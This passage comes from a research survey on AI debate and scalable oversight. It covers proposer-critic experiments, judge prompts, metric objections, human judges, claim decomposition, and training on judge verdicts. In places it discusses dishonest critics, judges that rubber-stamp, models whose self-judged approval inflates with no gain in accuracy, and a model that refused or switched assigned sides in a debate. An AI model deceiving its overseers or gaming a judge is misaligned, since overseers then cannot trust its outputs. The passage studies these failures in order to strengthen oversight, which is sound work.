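The last two columns are approximate. The paper reports accepted wrong answers as a share of all questions, and debate reduced that share by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with consultancy on the three successful pairs. The false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that judges accepted, fell by 23 to 28 points. Judges rejected about as many right answers in debate as in consultancy, so most of debate's gain comes from rejecting more wrong answers. For the other two pairs, the paper's results rule out only gains larger than about three to five points.

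The choice of baseline matters a great deal for the Opus judge. Compared with showing the judge the answer alone, debate slightly increased the number of wrong answers accepted, from 19 to 22. Its benefit came from 24 right answers that the judge no longer rejected. Opus 4.5 is sceptical of answers it could not have found itself, but the consultant's speeches made it too willing to accept them.

In one programming task, the program must build a tree with a given number of nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. With three nodes the smallest possible total is 5, but the proposer's program rejected only totals below 3. When the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, was given the answer alone, it ran the examples from the problem statement and approved the program. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried a total of 3 with three nodes, got a tree with a total of 5, and rejected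 the program.

In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues added three pairs working on competition mathematics. Two of these gained from debate, bringing the total to five of eight. The paper's summary says that debate had no effect on "the other two", but its results table shows three such pairs. The maths results also depend on the baseline. With gpt-oss, the judge scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, but 0.750 with the answer alone. The consultant's speeches had lowered the judge's score, and debate only made up for that loss. Compared with the answer alone, debate is clearly ahead on four of the eight pairs.

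### How much depends on the judge and its prompt

The size of the gain depends on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to work through an example independently. For one pair, the researchers repeated the verdicts on the same debates with a simpler prompt and with a stronger judge. The table gives macro-F1 for Qwen3.5-122B's programming answers.

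| Judge and prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original prompt | 0.692 | 0.833 | 0.140 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler prompt | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.073 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original prompt | 0.805 | 0.837 | 0.033 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler prompt | 0.820 | 0.839 | 0.019 (not significant) |

When a simpler prompt replaces the sceptical one, debate scores hardly change but consultancy scores rise, which narrows the gap. The paper treats 7.3 points as the fairer estimate of debate's lead with the original judge, because the sceptical prompt had lowered the consultancy score. In some debates, the sceptical prompt also led the judge to invent a bug in a correct program that both the proposer and the critic had approved. But with gpt-oss-20B as judge, the simpler prompt lowered macro-F1 in every format, partly because the judge produced more verdicts that the software couldn't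 read.

That a critic helps less when the judge is stronger is less worrying for scalable oversight, which is about judges weaker than the systems they supervise. But a study that uses a judge nearly as capable as the system it supervises will understate what a critic can add.

### Rebuttals added nothing to the verdicts

On the three successful pairs, judges who saw only the answer and the critic's opening gave the same verdict on 94% to 99% of questions as judges who saw the full debate. For the Opus pair, the shorter format used about 57,000 tokens per puzzle, compared with 108,000 for the full debate, and cost about half as much.

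With the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, the rebuttals did change verdicts, turning 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections, but its macro-F1 did not improve. This evidence covers verdicts by models with no debate training. Rebuttals might still help in training, or against a critic that deliberately makes false objections, but the experiments test neither.

### Two conditions for a useful critic

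*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* explains the split between the pairs with two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. The researchers measured the second condition by having Claude Opus read samples of correct verdicts and record whether the judge had checked anything itself.

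| Pair | Accuracy, judge with the answer alone | Accuracy, critic | Accuracy, judge after debate | Verdicts with checking, consultancy | Verdicts with checking, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 63% | 78% | 81% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini | 76% | 91% | 92% | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen, larger | 78% | 89% | 88% | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss | 83% | 80% | 83% | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen, smaller | 75% | 76% | 78% | 67% | 53% |

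In one gpt-oss debate, the critic pointed out that the program failed when the input was 0. The judge wrongly replied that the code handled that case separately, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

Both conditions hold for the top three pairs and fail for the bottom two, so these five pairs cannot show whether each condition is necessary. No person checked the behaviour ratings. The researchers present the conditions as a hypothesis and suggest testing them on a small labelled sample before relying on debate.

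In every row of the table, the judge is about as accurate after a debate as the critic, so a program that copied the critic's stance would have done about as well. Elasky and colleagues found more direct signs of copying. The judge's recall was between 0.775 and 0.903 when the critic was right, and between 0.466 and 0.564 when the critic was wrong. The drop was largest for the larger Qwen pair, whose judge had done some checking in nearly all of the correct verdicts that were reviewed. The researchers say the judges are probably mostly "rubber stamping".

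Harder questions could explain some of the drop, since a critic makes more mistakes on them and so would any judge. A fairer test would compare the judge's verdicts with and without the critic on the questions the critic got wrong. If the judge is right more often without the critic, the critic has misled it. The researchers also want to try judges and critics from different families, since models from one family may miss the same errors.

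### Julian Michael's objections

Julian Michael, first author of the 2023 study with human debaters, raised two objections in a comment on the post. The first is that macro-F1 favours judges who divide their verdicts more evenly. Suppose half of the answers are right and two judges guess at random, one accepting 50% of the answers and the other accepting 90%. Their macro-F1 scores are 0.50 and 0.40. (Michael's comment gave 0.18 for the second judge, which is too low, but his point stands.) Judges accept more answers after a consultancy than after a debate, so debate might have scored higher for this reason alone.

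Elasky and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in macro-F1 and responded with two calculations. For the larger Qwen pair on code, the judge accepted 79.0% of answers after a debate and 86.4% after a consultancy. Judges who guessed at random but accepted answers at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about one point, while the actual difference was 14 points. They also calculated balanced accuracy, which rose by 5.8 to 14.3 points in the same five pairs and did not change significantly in the other three. Plain accuracy also rose in those five pairs, by 2.5 to 10.9 points.

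A change of threshold could still raise balanced accuracy or J without making the judge any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A judge with a d′ of 1 has a J of 0.38 at the best threshold and 0.24 at a lenient one. But a stricter threshold would make the judge accept fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones. In the three successful pairs of the May paper, debate cut the acceptance of wrong answers by 23 points or more, while judges accepted as many right answers as before or slightly more. A stricter threshold alone therefore doesn't explain the gains, and the reply succeeds against this objection.

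Michael's second objection was that critics who are free to agree aren't adversaries. In the Opus pair, the critic disagreed with 25 answers, 23 of which were wrong, so its disagreement was strong evidence that an answer was wrong. But it agreed with 24 of the 47 wrong answers, and no one argued against those.

An assigned opponent would have attacked all 47 wrong answers and all 72 right ones. The judge would learn nothing from its stance and would have to assess its objections on their merits. The free critic works because the model is trying to classify answers honestly. A dishonest critic could agree with a wrong answer, and a judge who copies the critic would accept it. These results support using an honest critic to help a weaker judge, but they provide little evidence about a dishonest one. An experimenter can test a dishonest critic by instructing it to agree with some wrong answers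 and object to some right ones.

### People judging an AI system's answer

There is less evidence on how people judge a single answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, ran two studies in which people saw an answer that the AI system had chosen. The questions covered law, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that the AI system was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 75% of questions. Each question had two options, one of them correct, so a participant who rejected a wrong answer was left with the right one.

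In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, chatting with GPT-3.5 for about seven minutes per question. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, slightly but significantly below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's own answer. Half of them first read arguments for both options. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but an exploratory comparison found that they were more accurate on the questions where the model was wrong. That result is consistent with what Kenton and colleagues found for model judges in open debate.

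The second study gave people much more time. Its 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, reading GPT-4's answer and argument and then researching online for about 20 minutes per question. Half also received a list of research questions written by GPT-4. Those with the list scored 73% and those without it scored 74%. Ten other people who did their own research without seeing an AI answer also scored 73%, so reading the answer and then researching it was no better on average than doing either alone.

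After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This was true even of the second wave of participants, who earned $15 for most of the questions they got right. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. Someone who confirms one true detail in a wrong answer may trust the rest of it more. However, the study did not randomly assign anyone to do research without seeing the answer first, so the added confidence may also come from sources that non-experts easily misread.

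### Requiring a fixed amount of evidence

A judge could accept an answer only after it has passed enough checks, rather than relying on a general impression. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, develop the theory for a person reviewing one claim by a language model. The claim stays fixed, and the person rejects it as soon as a check fails or the allowed rounds run out.

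Their rule starts with an evidence score of 1 and needs two numbers for each check.

- q is the highest probability that a false claim passes the check when the person carries it out properly.
- c is the lowest probability that the person does carry it out properly.

When a fallible person performs the check, a false claim passes with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). Each passed check divides the evidence score by this bound. If the person accepts a claim only when its score reaches 1/δ, they accept a false claim with probability at most δ, however the model answers.

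Suppose that each check catches a false claim half the time and that the person performs 95% of checks properly. The limit is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525. For a δ of 5%, the score must reach 20. Four passed checks give only 13.2, so five are needed. A true claim must also pass all five. If the model answers adequately 98% of the time, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim is (0.98 × 0.95)⁵, or 70%.

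This replaces the judge's threshold with one that has a known error rate, and the 5% limit on that rate holds whatever share of the claims is true. How far to trust an acceptance still depends on that share. At these rates, about 95% of accepted claims are true if 60% of all claims are true, but only about 42% are if 5% of all claims are true.

Finding q is difficult. Zhang and colleagues use the example of a conference schedule, where the organiser picks one requirement at random from a complete list and compares it with the records. A schedule with one conflict among 20 requirements fails that check one time in 20, regardless of the model's output. Few questions can be divided into a complete list of requirements like this, and nobody knows a comparable limit for a critic's objections to a program. The paper's experiments used a second language model as the reviewer, so they provide no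 evidence about human reviewers. Answers that the reviewer accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

### Measuring whether the truth has an advantage

Accuracy, J and macro-F1 all measure the judge's verdicts on whichever answers a model happened to give. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues designed the agent score difference to avoid this. As in the earlier example, it is the logarithm of the judge's belief in a defended true answer minus the logarithm of its belief in a defended false one.

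The case against accuracy as a measure of oversight uses a method called OpenTrust, in which the AI system picks any answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would have high accuracy even though it involves no oversight. OpenTrust's agent score difference is ln 1 − ln 1 = 0, because the judge believes a false answer as fully as a true one.

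The measure is defined for yes/no questions, so it applies to "Is A correct?" It could not score a debate between two proposers whose answers are both wrong, because neither would have a true answer to argue for. But A is either correct or not, so one of those two claims is always true. The experimenter would test each answer twice, once with an AI system arguing that it is correct and once with an AI system arguing that it is not, and record the judge's belief in the claim being argued each time.

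Right and wrong answers need to be averaged separately and then weighted equally, because proposers are usually right more than half the time. Suppose a judge who cannot tell right from wrong always gives "correct" a probability of 0.9 after hearing it defended, and "not correct" a probability of 0.3 after hearing that defended. The difference is ln 0.9 − ln 0.3, or 1.10, for a right answer and −1.10 for a wrong one. If 73.7% of answers are right, the average over all answers is 0.52, which reflects only the judge's preference for accepting and not an advantage for the truth. Weighting the two groups equally gives 0. Balanced accuracy corrects accuracy in the same way.

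The proposer-critic transcripts cannot provide these numbers because the critic chooses its stance, so only one of the two arguments is recorded. To measure the difference, researchers would have to assign stances again, at least in a test set, which means asking models to argue against answers they think are right. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes current models can imitate a dishonest system reasonably well. That assumption can fail, as it did in the pilots with non-programmers, where Claude 3 Opus refused or changed sides.

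## Judging answers that are each partly right

A long answer usually mixes right and wrong claims, unlike a program, which either passes its tests or fails them. Suppose a town council asks two AI systems what to do about an old footbridge. Each system writes a report with ten factual claims and a recommendation, and both reports cover the same ten points.

Two of those points decide the matter: the state of the foundations, and how long the bridge would last after a repair. The river has washed out the ground under the foundations, and a repair would last about five years. Report B has both points right, but according to report A, the foundations are sound and a repair would last 30 years. The other eight points are background, such as the length of the bridge and how many people cross it each day. Report A has all eight right and report B has three.

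Suppose report A gets eight of ten claims right but wrongly recommends repairing a bridge. Report B gets only five of ten right but rightly recommends replacing it. A judge asked which answer is correct can't truthfully pick either one. Picking A endorses a repair that won't last, and picking B endorses five false claims. "Neither" is strictly true, but a judge would say the same about two worthless reports.

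Asking whether each report is correct doesn't help until somebody defines "correct".

| Standard for "correct" | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim and the recommendation are right | No | No |
| The recommendation is right | No | Yes |
| At least 70% of the claims are right | Yes | No |
| At least half of the claims are right | Yes | Yes |

Depending on the grading standard, the same pair of partly right answers can count as both wrong, one right or both right. Readers therefore can't interpret the share of both-wrong cases in a study of long answers unless the study publishes its standard. The judge also needs to use the same standard as the grader. If the answer key goes by the recommendation, and a judge accepts a report with a wrong recommendation because most of the report is accurate, the experimenter records a false positive, even though the judge may have assessed every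 background claim correctly.

An unstated standard can also drift. *QUEST* (2026), a paper on training AI systems to search the web and write reports, used a model judge to score each report against a list of criteria. When the researchers removed the reference report that anchored the scale, roughly half of the reports scored close to the maximum of 1.

### Better in every respect, better in some, or wrong in the same place

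Sometimes one answer is better however anyone weighs the claims. If report C copies report A but also gets the length of the bridge wrong, A is better, so "which is better?" has a correct answer. But a judge who correctly chooses A still leads the council to repair a bridge that should be demolished.

If report A gets eight factual claims right, and report B gets only five right but also gets the recommendation right, B is better only when the recommendation counts for more than three claims. Two careful judges can weight the recommendation differently and disagree about which report is better without either making a factual mistake. An experimenter who wants to score their choices as right or wrong has to state the weights in the instructions.

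Both answers can also contain the same error, even if one is better. Suppose both reports wrongly say that the council needs no permit to work in the river. A debate is unlikely to expose the error, because each system would have to attack a claim in its own report. Someone still has to check a sample of the claims on which the reports agree, because agreement between models is not independent confirmation, as *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) cautions.

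### Four questions for the judge

An experimenter can put four different questions to the judge about the footbridge reports.

| Question | Verdict | What the verdict leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Which report is better overall? | A if the judge counts claims, B if the judge cares most about the decision | Whether either is good enough to use, and why one won |
| Is each report acceptable? | Neither, one or both, depending on the standard | Which part failed, and which report is better if both get the same verdict |
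| Which claims are wrong? | Two in A, five in B | How much each error matters, and what is missing |
| What should the merged answer say? | Replace the bridge, with all ten facts right | How good each original report was |

Even people who know the subject find it hard to judge which answer is better overall. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, had five experts, four of them computer scientists, rank three AI-written reports at a time. Each comparison took 45 to 50 minutes, and the experts agreed only 55% of the time. On individual questions, an automated benchmark's scores correlated weakly with the experts' rankings (0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement). The correlation was 0.36 where the experts agreed. The benchmark matched the experts better when results were averaged over many questions, so overall preferences are more useful for ranking systems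 than for deciding a single pair.

Judges may also avoid calling two answers equally good. Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) collected 7,323 comparisons of paragraph-length answers in *LFQA-E* and let experts declare a tie. When experts called a tie, the best of seven models also called a tie 9.2% of the time in English and 14.6% in Chinese. These were older models such as GPT-4o, but the result is a reason to check how often a judge uses a "neither is better" option before relying on that option.

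Judging answers both separately and in pairs can recover some of what each method misses on its own. *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) checked each report against task-specific requirements and then compared pairs of reports on points such as reasoning and synthesis. In one example, two reports cover Japan's market for elderly consumers, but one estimates total demand and the other describes different groups of buyers. Both may meet the requirements and still be useful for different things. The combined method matched human preferences on 69 of 80 pairs. In a separate test on 119 reports that the researchers had deliberately revised, it scored 64.2% on macro-F1 for recognising changes in quality, compared with 37.8% for scoring each report separately. A model made these judgements without a debate.

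The judge can only merge the reports correctly after working out which claims are wrong, and the merged report is a new answer that no critic has attacked. It would also keep the false claim about the permit, although it looks like the most useful answer because the council wants one good report.

In *Writeup*, an account of OpenAI's debate research in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe asking the judge whether a claim together with an objection is more accurate and helpful than the claim alone. This question does not require either answer to be correct. A debater can also concede an objection, which then becomes part of that debater's argument. System B's objection about the foundations would improve report A, and system A's objection about the number of daily users would improve report B, so the judge could accept both objections.

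Under the 2019 rules, however, one disputed objection settled the whole debate, and the researchers let the dishonest debater choose it. System A could therefore win by steering the debate to the number of daily users. The researchers also told judges that exactly one debater was trying to be helpful and truthful. This guarantees an honest debater instead of a correct answer, which doesn't help when both systems have made honest mistakes.

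### Breaking a report into claims

When judges evaluate one precise claim at a time, each question has a correct answer again, because a precise claim and its denial cannot both be false. An experimenter could apply this to the footbridge reports in five steps.

1. Split each report into claims that contain one piece of information and make sense on their own. The instructions in *FactReasoner* (2025), a method for checking long texts, also forbid correcting mistakes while splitting.
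2. Give each claim a weight before anyone sees the debate.
3. List what a good report must cover, and record each missing point as an error of its own.
4. Mark which claims depend on others, and add a claim that the recommendation follows from them.
5. Ask the judge to rule each claim true, false or impossible to decide.

Splitting an answer into too few claims can hide errors. *CREDENCE* (2026), a paper on splitting claims to check them, gives the example of a sentence saying that a gene variant affects two proteins and causes a type of nerve cell to degenerate. The evidence supported the claims about the proteins but contradicted the one about nerve cells. A model accepted the whole sentence, but rejected the false claim once the claims were separated. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports the same pattern of accepting a compound claim on partial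 evidence.

But splitting a claim into smaller ones can also make verdicts worse. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised the F1 score by about 0.06 on one dataset when each smaller claim came with its own evidence, but noisy smaller claims without matching evidence lowered macro-F1 by about 0.07 on another. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting numerical claims into sub-questions reduced accuracy, mainly because some sub-questions led the model away from the facts that mattered. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion that guarantees splitting a claim will preserve its truth.

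More claims also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge rules correctly on 90% of claims and the errors are independent, all ten rulings on a report are right only 35% of the time. The rulings on the two decisive claims are both right 81% of the time, so a judge with limited time should start with those.

### Weights, omissions and claims that depend on each other

*VetScore* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) weights claims by how much harm a wrong one could do. The method, designed for veterinary answers, measures whether the cited excerpts support each claim, but the same weights can apply to true and false claims. A rater gives each claim a harm score from 1 to 5, and the claim's weight is that score raised to the power of 2.426. The weights are therefore 1, 5.4, 14.4, 28.9 and 49.6, so a claim rated 5 counts about as much as four claims rated 1, 2, 3 and 4 together.

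If a rater gives the two decisive points about the footbridge a 5 and the eight background points a 2, the total weight is 2 × 49.6 + 8 × 5.4, or about 142. Report A gets only the background points right, so it scores 43 out of 142, or 30%. Report B gets the two decisive points and three background points right, so it scores 81%. With equal weights, A led by 80% to 50%. If the rater gives the background points a 4 instead, A leads again, by 70% to 56%.

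The verdict therefore depends on the ratings, which are harder to agree on than the facts. In the veterinary study, agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), was 0.623 on whether a source supported a claim and 0.462 on harm scores. An experimenter should report how often a reasonable change in the weights would reverse the verdict.

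Omissions need a separate check, because a report consisting of one true claim would score 100%. Kartáč and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address omissions. The benchmark that Hwang and colleagues examined checks for them with a list of points that a good answer must include, and scores the share that each report covers. This works when someone knows what belongs on the list. On an open research question, the most important omission may be a point that neither the list's author nor the debaters have thought of.

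When claims depend on one another, the number a report gets right can change with how the experimenter words them. Report A's claim that a repair would last 30 years follows from its mistake about the foundations, so counting both as errors penalises one mistake twice. If the experimenter rewrites the dependent claim as "if the foundations were sound, a repair would last 30 years", it may well be true. Report A would then have nine of ten claims right, but its recommendation would be just as bad.

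A report can mislead even when all its claims are true. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, took summaries of books and television episodes, split them into events and rewrote them with the events in a different order. In one example, a man's violence came before a breakup and the woman's outing with someone else. The reordered version made the outing look like the cause of the violence. They measured how often a checker would score an accurate summary above a reordered one, where guessing gives 50%. A method that used a model to verify each fact separately scored 50.45%. The same model reading the whole text scored 64.23%, the best of the existing methods they tried.

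Debates can go wrong in the same way. Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters often broke a physics problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. Adding a claim about whether the recommendation follows from the facts (step 4) gives the judge somewhere to record this error. That claim is often the hardest to check, though, and splitting the report does not make it easier.

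### FindTheFlaws

Evidence on partly right answers comes mostly from tests of how well models and people find errors in long texts. The most relevant for oversight is *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026). It has five datasets, covering medicine, mathematics and science, programming, law and Lojban. Experts checked long solutions and recorded what was wrong with the flawed ones. Eight models then had to decide whether each solution was flawed and, if so, name the flaw the experts had found. Another model decided whether their descriptions matched the experts'.

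| Material | Flawed or not? Best model (F1) | Flawed or not? Expert (F1) | Names the flaw, best model | Names the flaw, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult medical questions | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 0.80 | Not tested | 69% | Not tested |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments with the right verdict but faulty reasoning | Not tested | Not tested | 40% | 26% |

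F1 and the percentages are different measures, so the gap between them is weak evidence by itself that detecting a flaw and naming it are separate skills. Clearer evidence is that GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling whether the science solutions were flawed, but worse at naming the flaw.

The arguments in the bottom row are closest to report B, which reaches a sound recommendation through several false claims. Even the best model found the flaw the experts had identified in only 40% of these arguments. This may be partly because such an argument has several faults and the experts did not all pick the same one, as their own figure of 26% suggests. Still, a judge who checks only the conclusion will miss these errors, and an answer key that covers only conclusions will not show that the judge missed them.

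Arguments for a correct answer are often flawed. An extended version of *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes 648 programming problems for which GPT-4 wrote an argument on each side. Annotators found problems in 323 of the arguments for the correct verdict. The argument for a guaranteed correct answer may therefore be flawed, and some judges in two-answer experiments may have chosen the right answer for a bad reason.

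Experts also disagree about individual sentences. In the arguments about surgery, at least two reviewers examined each of 2,383 sentences. They found no problem with 55%, agreed that 25% were flawed, and split on the remaining 20%. Recchia and colleagues left the disputed sentences out of the scoring, which is sensible for testing a model but makes the task easier than judging a real report. They also flagged 20 two-option questions where the official answer was better than the alternative but perhaps not correct. In two of these, both medical, neither option was the best treatment.

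The datasets are limited as evidence about oversight because people or models introduced some of the errors on purpose, and these may differ from the errors of a system trying to mislead a judge. The study also tested models as critics of fixed texts, so it doesn't show whether a critic's objections would help a weaker judge.

### Debate on long reports is still mostly a proposal

No published experiment seems to have tested debate before a weaker judge on long research reports or research plans. Even the proposer-critic experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* were about whether one answer to a puzzle, programming task or mathematics problem was correct. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes a theoretical protocol for open-ended work by AI agents, such as a data analysis with a loosely worded goal, but reports no experiment.

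The nearest working example is in essay marking. In *MADRAG* (2026), an advocate and a sceptic discuss one trait of an essay at a time, such as its organisation, and a model judge gives the score. The sceptic may mention only weaknesses. Both sides can be telling the truth, since an essay can have strengths and weaknesses in the same trait, so refuting one side doesn't settle the score. Only the judge sees example essays for each possible score, which gives it a standard the debaters cannot influence directly. However, the system is designed to mark students' essays, not to oversee a model that knows more than the judge.

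Weak judges may struggle to compare partly right answers even with a list of criteria. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that a weak judge could not tell expert human writing from model writing in any of three domains, whereas criteria developed with one strong judge also worked with another. A critic might help a weak judge see the difference, but this has not been tested.

An experimenter could start with four versions of the footbridge report, pairing mostly right or mostly wrong background facts with a sound or unsound recommendation. Each judge would see one version, with or without a critic's objections, and rule separately on the recommendation and on each claim. If judges accept the unsound recommendation more often when the background is accurate, the accurate details are making it more believable. Comparing rulings made with and without objections would show whether objections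 reduce this effect. The answer key would be reliable because the experimenter would write the errors, and using a few dozen topics would keep the result from depending on one example.

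## Training on verdicts when no answer may be right

The 2018 debate proposal was a way to train AI systems. The judge's verdict becomes a reward that changes the model, and the developer usually discards the arguments and keeps the model that writes the answers. The training works if those answers improve. A judge who makes many mistakes can still improve a model if the mistakes are random. But if the judge keeps favouring the same kind of wrong answer, training will produce more answers of that kind.

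### Relative and absolute rewards

Most training on verdicts follows the same steps.

1. The model writes one or more answers to a question.
2. The judge gives a verdict, with or without a debate.
3. A rule turns the verdict into a number for each answer.
4. Training makes answers with above-average numbers more likely and the rest less likely.

The reward rule in step 3 can be relative or absolute. A relative rule compares two answers and gives the winner +1 and the loser −1. An absolute rule scores each answer only on its own verdict, for example 1 if the judge calls it correct and 0 otherwise. If every pair contains exactly one right answer and the judge is accurate, both rules give the higher reward to the same answer, but they can differ a lot when the model writes its own answers.

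Suppose a model is right 5% of the time and writes two independent answers to each question.

| Pair | Share of pairs | Relative reward | Absolute reward from an accurate judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither right | 90.25% | One wrong answer gains, the other loses | Nothing for either |
| Exactly one right | 9.5% | The right answer gains, the wrong one loses | 1 for the right answer, 0 for the wrong one |
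| Both right | 0.25% | One right answer gains, the other loses | 1 for each |

With a perfect judge, relative and absolute rewards give the same result on average, even though in nine pairs out of ten the relative reward ranks one wrong answer above another while the absolute reward is zero. Suppose the judge picks the right answer when exactly one is right and tosses a coin otherwise. A right answer meets a wrong one 95% of the time, so its average relative reward is 0.95, and a wrong answer's is −0.05. The absolute rewards are 1 and 0, and subtracting the average reward of 0.05, as training methods commonly do, gives 0.95 and −0.05 again. The relative reward is noisier because coin tosses decide most of the pairs.

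Training on verdicts can go wrong when the judge prefers some wrong answers to others. Suppose 5% of the model's answers are right, 25% are wrong but polished, and 70% are wrong and plain. The judge picks a right answer over a plain wrong one 90% of the time, can't tell a right answer from a polished wrong one, and picks a polished wrong answer over a plain one 80% of the time. Right answers then receive an average reward of 0.56, polished wrong answers 0.42, and plain wrong answers −0.19. Right answers receive the most, but there are five times as many polished wrong ones. If each kind's share grows in proportion to its current size multiplied by its average reward, the share of polished wrong answers initially grows almost four times as fast as the share of right ones.

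A debate could fix this by exposing the errors that polish hides. If the judge picked a right answer over either kind of wrong one 90% of the time, and chose evenly between the two wrong kinds, right answers would get an average reward of 0.76 and wrong answers of either kind −0.04.

An absolute reward from the same judge has the same weakness. Even a judge who accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones would give 68% of its rewards to wrong answers, because there are 19 wrong answers for each right one. These misplaced rewards do lasting harm mainly when they go to polished wrong answers rather than to wrong answers at random.

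Training with an absolute reward also requires the model to produce a right answer sometimes. If each answer has a 5% chance of being right, a batch of 16 answers to one question contains no right one 44% of the time, and a batch of 64 only 4% of the time, so more sampling helps. But if the model always solves 5% of the questions and never solves the others, more sampling won't produce a right answer to those others.

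### The argument that no right answer is needed

Rohin Shah, one of the researchers behind *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, gave a short account of debate that Stein-Perlman quoted in an online thread. Shah was speaking off the cuff and offered this procedure as one example of debate:

1. Sample two possible outputs for a task.
2. Have two AI systems, usually copies of one model, debate which output is better, with one assigned to each.
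3. Give the debater that the judge favours a reward of +1 and the other −1.
4. Use the winning and losing outputs as a preference pair to train the model on the original task, for instance with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred output more likely relative to the other.

Neither output has to be correct, because the judge is asked which one is better, and that question can have a true answer even when both are wrong. In the footbridge example, a report that gets the foundations right but the lifespan of a repair wrong is better than one that gets both wrong. A model that learns this preference will get the foundations right more often, and it can learn the lifespan from later pairs. Shah hopes debaters will say which output is better as well as they can, so that the reward is as good as their abilities allow.

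In his 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that researchers had done little work on how to choose between two wrong answers so that training on the choice improves the model. He expected this to be doable, but thought it might take much more human feedback and computing power.

The two positions are compatible, because Shah's argument depends on three conditions that Michael doubts anyone has yet shown how to meet. First, wrong answers must differ in how wrong they are. If the question is which numbers give 9 when squared, it is hard to say whether "9 and −9" or "4.5" is closer to the truth. The first has the right form and the second is nearer to 3, and training the model to prefer either one makes a wrong answer more common. Second, the judge must recognize which answer is better, not just which side argued better. Third, the better wrong answer must lead towards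 a right one. A program that handles one more case than its rival may be a step forward, or it may use a method that can never handle every case.

Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Varying Shades of Wrong*, tested the first two conditions without a debate, on tasks where the error in a wrong answer can be measured. In a shortest-path problem whose best route has length 5, for example, a route of length 8 is less wrong than one of length 11. When Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 compared two wrong answers directly, they picked the less wrong one 49.6% and 49.4% of the time, respectively, no better than chance. GPT-3.5 reached 59.0% when it scored the answers and the researchers kept only the tenth of pairs with the widest score gaps. The best result was 70.9%.

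Yao and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B on 4,000 pairs in which both answers were wrong. In the best cases, 7.0% of answers became correct and the remaining wrong answers became 9.0% less wrong. So training on wrong answers alone can help a little, at least with these models from 2024. But direct comparison, the format closest to step 2, did no better than chance. Shah's procedure needs debate to make such judges more accurate, and none of these experiments tested whether it does.

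### What happens when right answers are rare

The clearest evidence on low starting accuracy comes from *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), which studies training against a judge without debate. Zhou had small Qwen3 models answer grade-school maths problems in a fixed format that left no room for reasoning, which kept their accuracy to about 20%. The same model wrote the answers and judged them without a reference answer. Zhou then used DPO to train it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected.

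After training, the 4-billion-parameter model accepted 94% of its own answers, up from 72%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%. The judge's false positive rate rose from 65% to 91%. When Zhou instead rewarded answers for matching the answer key, accuracy rose by about three points and the judge's approval did not rise by more than that, so the inflated approval came from the judge's verdicts and not from the training method.

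According to the published rates, about 72% of the accepted answers and 97% of the rejected ones were wrong before training. If the two answers in a pair were independent, both were wrong in about 70% of the training pairs, and those pairs could only teach the model which wrong answers the judge preferred.

Zhou also notes that the gap between a judge's approval rate and the model's true accuracy can never exceed the share of wrong answers. The gap can be as large as 95 points for a model that is right 5% of the time, but at most 16 points for one that is right 84% of the time. In the latter case, Zhou measured a gap of about 9 points when the model could reason step by step.

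Neither stronger judges nor a panel of three judges from different model families solved the problem. The panel accepted 55% of the trained model's wrong answers even when all three judges had to agree. Making the judge commit to its own answer first cut the false positive rate from 72% to 1%. But by Zhou's figures, that judge could solve the problems itself about 93% of the time, so the method may not work on questions beyond the judge's ability.

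### Training debaters

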